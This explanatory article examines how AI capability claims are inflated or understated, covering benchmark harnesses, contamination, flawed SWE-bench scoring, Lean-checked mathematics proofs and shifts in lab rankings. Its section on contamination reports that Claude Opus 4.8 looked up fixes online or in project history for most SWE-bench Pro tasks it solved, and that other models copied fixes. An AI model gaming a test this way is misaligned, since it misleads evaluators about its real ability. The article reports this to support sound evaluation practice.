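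Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to none than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Yet the most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so the new model accounts for about 55 of the 92 points between the two headline scores, and the change of harness for the other 37. The headline exaggerated the gain, but a jump from 7.8% to 62.7% in the same harness is still enormous.

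Astra's Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while its Provider Adapter score is probably closer to what customers get, since OpenAI uses both features in its own products. Both features are general, which matters because 99.9% would mean much less if the harness had contained hints about the games. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and Astra built a maze solver for one of the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

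The harness also matters for comparisons with people. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt saying that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". The quotation doesn't mention that this figure comes from the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally as capable as people, and notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

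Testers can separate the effect of the model from that of its harness by running the old and new models in both harnesses. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of score with clear labels.

### Contamination and copied answers

A model can also score well because its training data included the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI coding, has 500 tasks from real open-source projects. In each task, the model gets a problem report and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The projects are public, so the original fixes can easily end up in training data.

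OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked for this. It had GPT-5 question three models from different labs about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to recall details they shouldn't have known. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or specific wording for some tasks. Gemini recited one fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had seen the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

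Some models look up the answer during the test instead. Hyrax (2026) reports a study by the coding company Cursor of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark built in a similar way. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the fix on the web or in the project's saved history for 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The tasks with looked-up fixes had contributed about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks by itself. Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

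Blocking internet access stops a model from looking up answers, but not from recalling answers it saw in training. The best protection is to use problems that nobody had solved when the training data ended. FrontierMath Erdős does this, but the protection won't last. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Models trained on those proofs could reproduce them from memory. Epoch AI can compare such models on the problems that were still open when their training data ended, but the number of those problems keeps shrinking.

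### Faulty and exploitable scoring

A test can also mark answers wrongly. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common flaw was that hidden tests required details the task never mentioned. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In other tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

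The leading models were already close to the practical limit on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. About 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks (82 tasks, or 59.4% of a set of 138) would be hard to solve without inside knowledge, however good a model was at programming. A model without that knowledge would have trouble scoring above 84%, so the small rise doesn't necessarily mean that coding progress was running out.

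OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that many of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 (27.4%), and engineers reviewing the tasks separately counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

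Flawed tests can raise scores as well as lower them. Tests that are too strict reject correct work, but some tests in SWE-bench Pro checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. The leading model's score of 80.3% is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. By the AI-assisted count, a model that passed every sound task and every task with lenient tests would score only about 77%. The leading model must therefore have passed some of the other broken tasks, whether by guessing what the tests required, remembering the fix or copying it.

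Someone has to read a sample of the model's failures on a benchmark to see whether it was really wrong, and a sample of its successes to see whether it really did the task, because the average score won't show either. This is slow, but it can completely change what a trend seems to show. Flaws in the benchmarks are part of the reason SWE-bench Verified made progress look slow and SWE-bench Pro made it look very fast.

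### Real advances that look like demos

People who have seen many bad demos may start to dismiss every new claim and miss real breakthroughs. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model had instead found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and this result was a genuine breakthrough.

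A low score can also be misleading. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 partly because its harness kept erasing its reasoning. More tools don't always help. When Anthropic gave its models the viral DNA in files, along with analysis tools, one of them noticed the repeats in only 32% of attempts. In 39% of attempts, it never read a long enough stretch of DNA to see more than one repeat.

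FrontierMath Erdős may also understate what models can do, because it requires a formal proof. The solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model could solve a problem like this and still reach its spending limit while writing the formal version, so a score of 0% doesn't show that the model produced no good ideas.

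An ability can seem new only because nobody had asked earlier models the right question. One of Astra's ten results was a proof that nonsofic groups, a kind of infinite group, exist. According to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Sol and Claude Fable later proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces. Both were already available to the public, so the ability may have existed before OpenAI's announcement. But knowing that another model has solved a problem is a valuable hint, because it shows that the problem is worth pursuing. Running the older models on problems that are still open would be a cleaner test.

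If an ability existed for months before anyone noticed it, dating it by its announcement makes progress look later and more sudden than it was.

### A checklist for new claims

The steps below sort a claim into one of three grades: demonstrated, independently confirmed or generally usable. A claim that fails a step keeps the last grade it reached.

1. Write the claim in one sentence that names the model, the task and the harness. If the announcement is too vague for this, there's nothing to grade yet.
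2. Look for something that outsiders can inspect, such as a proof, working code, data or a full transcript. An edited video isn't enough.
3. Find out how many cases and attempts there were, what people contributed and what everything cost, including the failures. A claim that passes these three steps is demonstrated. The repeats that Claude found in viral DNA are there for others to inspect, but its autonomy remains unproven until outsiders can see how much direction it had.
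4. Give an earlier model the same harness, budget and number of attempts. If it succeeds too, the result may be useful, but the ability isn't new.
5. See whether people outside the company got the same result on tasks that it didn't choose and the model couldn't have memorized, and whether anyone has audited the scoring. If so, the claim is independently confirmed. Astra's two official Erdős solutions qualify. Funding matters here too: as Epoch AI's *Open Problems* discloses, OpenAI paid for the creation of the original FrontierMath benchmark.
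6. Check whether the released model usually succeeds at the first attempt on people's own tasks, at a price they would pay, and whether checking its answers takes less work than doing the task themselves. Only then is the ability generally usable. Astra's ability to solve hard Erdős problems isn't, since it failed on 66 of the 68 within the $300 budget.

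## How were the mathematical breakthroughs claimed in 2025 and 2026 checked?

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so claims about AI are easier to settle in mathematics than in most fields. But even when a proof is correct, researchers must separately establish whether the result is new and how much people contributed to it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that code is correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026). In Lean, a proof is a kind of program. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Feeding its output into a proof of "if B, then C" gives a proof of "if A, then C". If a step is missing, the output of one function won't match the input the next one needs, and Lean rejects the proof.

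Lean expands a proof written in a convenient style into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks those steps. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

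A proof can pass this check and still not establish what its author claims, because the formal statement may be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a formal version that uses them without excluding 0 is false, since $0^3+1^3=1^3$. Lean would accept a one-line disproof of that version, and someone could mistakenly report that AI had refuted the theorem.

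The proof might also assume too much. An author can leave a gap by writing `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning, or declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. For example, an author who declares the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom can then prove it in one line. Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses. Most mathematics needs at most three standard ones: statements that imply each other count as equal, an element can be picked from any nonempty collection, and equivalent objects can be treated as the same.

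Even a perfect Lean check doesn't show whether anyone understands the proof, or whether somebody else published the result decades ago.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had found new solutions to ten Erdős problems, but it had only found published proofs. Bloom, whose catalog listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

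In a second, less well-known case from that month, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, problem 707, and had ChatGPT write the formal proof. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists this as a milestone. But while preparing their paper, Alexeev and Mixon discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, about three decades before Erdős first posed the problem. Their proof was correct, but Lean could not detect that a counterexample had already been published.

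Mistakes like these are much less likely with famous problems, because too many people would have noticed a solution.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water or air moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity (internal friction) and $f$ an outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems. For this one, it accepts a proof of any of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever if there is no outside force. Under C and D, some smooth flow breaks down when a suitable smooth force acts on it. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern flows that repeat at regular intervals in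 space.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, announced a proof of statements C and D of the official problem. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

A and C could both be true, because a smooth outside force might break down a flow that would have stayed smooth without it. OpenAI's proof therefore met the prize's terms without settling whether flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts on them. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof of breakdown with no outside force. If their proof is correct and covers the starting flows that the prize problem allows, A is false. It would also confirm C by another route,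 since zero is a smooth force.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote and verified the Lean version of the September proof in 17 hours. The files are public, so anyone can repeat the check. But two days after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* still described the proof as not independently verified. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize, so the lack of an award is not yet evidence about whether the proof is right. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money.

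The result was new, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a flow in infinitely many layers. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained, each layer adds a small, rapidly varying correction, which the slower flow beneath amplifies until the correction takes over. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could produce breakdowns this way only with a force that wasn't smooth. The AI-assisted teams worked out how to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

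OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They began it after hearing a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumor apparently referred to Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had actually solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents and passed useful ideas between the groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

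Whether Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished work helped is still in dispute. They had stored drafts in sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on them and says he got no clear answer, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products improved its models. Outsiders would need to examine the training data to settle this, since a Lean file can't show what a model was trained on.

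### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), all by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

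Citing all 722 manuscripts as proven theorems would therefore be wrong. A specialist checking a formalized manuscript mainly has to compare the formal statement with the claim, but someone has to read the whole argument in each of the others. In late November, mathematicians still had thousands of pages of AI-written proofs to go through, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

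One of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called it "a colossal shock" and said he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. The full hypothesis implies the weaker one, so November's proof, described below, confirms the October result even for someone who hasn't checked OpenAI's argument.

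Reading such proofs is slow even for specialists. OpenAI sent the computer scientist Henry Yuen a proof on a problem in quantum information that started from his own paper. He presumed the proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version. But in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he calls the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque", with a leap of intuition at the key step.

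### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers for which the sum itself doesn't converge. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the known zeros at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, every zero of this function has real part $\tfrac12$. If he was right, the number of primes up to $x$ differs from a standard smooth estimate by at most a constant times $\sqrt{x}\log x$. Hundreds of papers explore the consequences.

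Alpöge announced a proof on November 20, 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude. He posted a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. The next day, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof, as reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks, which HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes. Between them, they covered the main ways in which a Lean proof can mislead:

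| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Missing or broken files | Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors |
| Wrong statement | He confirmed that the proof targets the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library |
| Hidden assumptions | He found only the three standard axioms |
| A bug in Lean's kernel | Independent checkers also accepted the proof: nanoda in 28 minutes, con-leche in 3 |
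| Malicious code in the source files | The Lean and Mathlib communities checked an inert export, which contains the proof but can't run code |

A fourth checker, lean4lean, hit its limit on computing steps in five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Formal proofs also show that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, can't accept an invalid argument.

The statement deserves the most attention, because all the checkers could agree on a perfect proof of the wrong thing. Here it came from people who had no stake in this proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier. In ordinary notation, it is

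$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\;\Longrightarrow\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The condition $s\neq 1$ is a precaution. Zeta has no finite value at 1, and so no zero there, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns zeta one at 1 too. Anyone who checks a formal statement has to go through small choices like this one.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter proofs, a readable one with about 300,000 lines of code and a compact one with about 76,000. IThome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for steps to simplify, and packed the result up again. Some parts needed new arguments. A volunteer project had tried to delete unused code, but this removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

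The cut from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 is slightly overstated, because the smaller figure leaves out comments and blank lines. With those included, the compact version has about 113,000 lines, so the reduction still exceeds 99%. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version on November 26 and found no errors. The new versions also prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

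The proof now seems very unlikely to be wrong, but it is still hard to understand. Claude wrote all the code and documentation in the shortened versions, and their authors cautioned that no mathematician had read them through. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page explanation with help from several AI models, but parts of it are still missing. Alpöge isn't an expert in some of the mathematics that Claude used. He claimed that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and several outlets repeated the figure, but three days later he said he had been joking.

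Alpöge's account is also the main evidence of what he and Claude each contributed. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses something like differentiation, which whole numbers lack. Alpöge writes that he found a suitable substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude proposed how long the chain should be. He adds that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skillful jockey on a fast horse. Nobody has shown how far Claude would have got with an average mathematician.

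Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has drafted a rival proof, which he worked on for almost 12 years without AI. The draft is more than 900 pages long and takes a completely different approach. Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps, according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Masullo says it isn't fit for submission, so its correctness remains unconfirmed.

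### What the sceptics say

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, is the best-known case for doubting language models. It argued that a language model strings together words from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. On this view, readers supply the meaning themselves and mistake fluent text for understanding. The paper also warned that training datasets had become too large to document, which makes contamination hard to rule out. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument to the AI business, treating much of what companies say about AI as hype that helps their sales.

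The Erdős episode fits this criticism almost perfectly, because a company executive presented retrieved proofs as discoveries. The criticism has some force for Navier–Stokes, since the agents could read a stored copy of the internet and used a strategy that people had published. It is much weaker for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the training data can't have contained a finished proof if none existed, and the checkers' results don't depend on whether fluent text impresses anyone.

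Still, the proof doesn't refute everything in the 2021 paper. Lean checks how symbols are manipulated, so a valid proof can't show that its author understood what they mean. The paper didn't claim that such a system couldn't produce a new theorem, although people often use the phrase "stochastic parrot" as if it had. The paper's point about hype also still applies. Alpöge published the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, though he rejects a cynical reading of the timing.

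Many mathematicians accept that the proof is correct but have other objections. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all", in remarks collected by The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, thinks that it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Better verification won't resolve these disagreements, because they are about what mathematics is for.

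The reactions of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, are useful evidence because he had publicly described AI's limits. In September 2025, he wrote that AI could help an expert get unstuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By August 2026, he was ranking that summer's new results by how much they excited him (Aaronson, 2026). His reaction to November's results, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, was "HOLY SHIT" four times in a row. According to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, he now thinks for the first time that a solution may be approaching for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve.

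### What checkable answers show about the pace

Formalizing proofs has become faster. In August 2025, Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalizing a one-page textbook proof took days or even weeks, even when all the necessary definitions already existed. Thirteen months later, Astra formalized a research proof about Navier–Stokes in 17 hours. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is people's working time and the second is an AI system's running time, but the research proof was also a much larger task.

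The new theorems also came much sooner than forecasters expected. Zvi writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis around 2035, and that Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement. This shows that the forecasters underestimated AI, but not that progress sped up, because a steady trend that was steeper than they assumed would have surprised them just as much.

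Like benchmark scores, the number of solved problems can surge while ability rises steadily. Labs also put far more computation into some problems than others. The use of 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes reflected partly a gain in ability and partly a bigger computing budget.

Knowing about the failures would help to separate the two, but Tao complains that AI companies rarely disclose them. OpenAI did say that it tried all the open Millennium problems in September. But it then moved agents from the others to Navier–Stokes, so even this disclosure doesn't give a fair success rate like the one FrontierMath Erdős provides.

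How much these results show about AI's ability at other work depends on how well the methods transfer. In mathematics, a lab can train its next model on the proofs that Lean accepts. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects such methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI research. But the newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The Riemann proof doesn't show which view is right, because a wedding plan can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof.

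## What does it show that labs keep overtaking each other?

Outside mathematics there is rarely a checker like Lean, so people often judge the race between labs by which model tops a ranking. The leader changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leaders from then until June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days.

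Changes in the top-scoring model are weaker evidence of speed than they sound, because in nearly half of them OpenAI replaced its own model. In Epoch AI's table of scores up to early August 2026, 17 models after GPT-4 set a new record. OpenAI made twelve of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Eight of OpenAI's twelve replaced another OpenAI model.

Some of the leads are also too small to mean much. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro on the index by 161 to 160. Epoch AI adjusts old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, and its July analysis had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. A later edition put Fable 5 back ahead by 0.8. The 90% interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so it is unclear which model was better.

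The pattern has continued. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points of Fable 5 without passing it. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on its own index. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then released new flagships within ten days. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Zvi notes that the two are level on the ECI.

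PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said the frontier had "changed hands again" because Fable 5.2, with 65 points on Artificial Analysis's index, had moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. By TecAdmin's dates, though, Google released Carbon a day after Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.2 didn't overtake a model that was already out. The rise from 53 to 65 since September doesn't measure progress, because Artificial Analysis switched to a new version of its index in between.

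### Why the lead can change often at any speed

Suppose four labs each improve by 15 points a year on the ECI, close to the recent trend. Each releases a model every 16 weeks, and the releases are evenly staggered, so a new model comes out every four weeks. It beats the previous leader by about 1.2 points, which is four weeks' worth of progress, and loses the lead four weeks later.

Now halve the trend to 7.5 points a year. The lead still changes every four weeks, but the margin falls to about 0.6 points. Someone who only counted the changes couldn't tell these two worlds apart. In general, if $N$ labs improve at $s$ points a year and each releases a model every $T$ weeks, the time between new leaders and the margin are

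$$\text{tenure} = \frac{T}{N}\ \text{weeks}, \qquad \text{margin} = \frac{s}{52}\cdot\frac{T}{N}\ \text{points}$$

The speed $s$ appears only in the margin.

| Labs | Points gained per year | Weeks between a lab's releases | New leader every | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 4 weeks | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 7.5 | 16 | 4 weeks | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 2 weeks | 0.6 points |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 8 weeks | 2.3 points |

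In the third row, the labs release smaller updates more often. The lead changes hands twice as often as in the first row, although nothing else has sped up.

The real record contains a similar case. Between February 29 and June 20, 2024, four models took the lead, and together they raised the record by only 3.8 points. Over the next six months only two models took the lead, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, but they raised the record by 12.7 points. The lead changed hands less often during the period of faster progress. Those two releases account for over a third of the rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5, so it's worth looking at how much each new leader raised the record.

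The example also shows that a lab can drop off the list of leaders by falling only slightly behind. If one of the four labs were always two points (about seven weeks) behind the others, it would never lead, even if it improved as fast as they did. So the absence of Meta and xAI from Epoch AI's list of leaders doesn't mean that their models have stopped improving.

### Matching time as a test

Overtaking shows how many labs can compete at the top. During GPT-4's long lead, only one could. Overtaking also shows how fast methods spread. The most informative measure of this is the matching time, which is how long it takes another lab's model to do as well as the one that set the record.

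A short matching time is also evidence that the original advance was real. If a model scored well only because of contamination, or because its developer had tuned it to one test, a rival that copied the general approach shouldn't get the same gains across many tests. (Rivals could share the same contaminated data, so this isn't proof.)

Reasoning models are the best example. When OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, outsiders had to rely mostly on the company's account of how it worked. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and described its training method. Stanford HAI explains that the method needs neither labeled data nor a second model as a critic. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and fixed rules score them, for example by whether the final result is correct. Training then makes the better answers more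 likely. Anyone with enough computing power could try this, so outsiders could test the idea without having to trust OpenAI.

R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, against 135.8 for o1-preview. A day after R1's release, Google released a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that scored 136.2. Google can't have copied R1 in a day, so at least two labs besides OpenAI had separately made reasoning models work within about four months of o1-preview.

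The table gives matching times for four OpenAI models, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates. These times are rough because a model can fall short of the score it needs to match by less than the error in its own score.

| Model | Released | Matched by another lab | Time | Matched by an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 12 months | after 16 months |
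| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | after 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 months | after 7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 months | after 8 months |

Rivals took much longer to catch up with GPT-4 than with its successors, but catch-up times show no clear trend after GPT-4. R1's four-month catch-up also looks less typical when compared with the seven months that open-weight models needed to match the full o1.

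The result also depends on the test. On WeirdML, the coding benchmark that showed no clear acceleration, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also finds that an open model needed more than a year to match GPT-4, but that R1 didn't fully catch up with its closed rivals. Models with matching scores may also differ in usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", whereas they consider newer open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but an index can miss the difference they describe.

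How quickly one lab matches another is weak evidence about whether the frontier is speeding up. A lab that has fallen behind can temporarily improve faster than the frontier by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, which is one alternative explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or 7 points.

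These figures seem inconsistent, because the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points at the recent rate of 14 points a year. This is partly because the lag in months and the gap in points can measure different distances. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.0. The first closed model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1 five months earlier. By April the record was 158.6. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind the first closed model to reach its level, but 7.6 points, or about six and a half months of progress, behind the best one.

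yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, draws the same distinction using Artificial Analysis's index. In June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 and so matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in AISI's earlier tests. On short, narrow tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, but on longer simulated attacks it was closer to Opus 4.5, released seven months before it. AISI also says that in April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, so the lag in months could shrink while the capability gap with the best closed model grew. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center,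 judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

More recent estimates of the lag are slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, have trailed American models on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

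All these lags measure the age of closed models that open models have already matched. They don't show how long open models will take to match today's best closed models, which we can only learn by waiting. Fable 5 came out on June 9, and on November 19 Zvi wrote that no open model was in its class yet, so the matching time is already more than five months and still growing.

### Are the top labs converging?

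Stanford HAI's 2026 report concludes that the leading models are converging. Its main evidence comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The top four were within 22 points of each other, compared with 97 in the previous year's report.

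If Arena's ratings work like the chess ratings they imitate, a model that is $d$ points ahead should win a share of the votes equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with a 97-point lead wins 64% of the votes, and one with a 22-point lead wins 53%. So most voters would hardly notice if the fourth-place model replaced the first-place one.

The report also gives gaps in percent, which is less helpful because Arena ratings have no natural zero. The best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 7 points (0.5%) in August 2024 to 49 points (3.4%) in March 2026. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the predicted votes would stay the same, but the 3.4% would become 2%. A 49-point lead means the closed model wins about 57% of the votes between the two.

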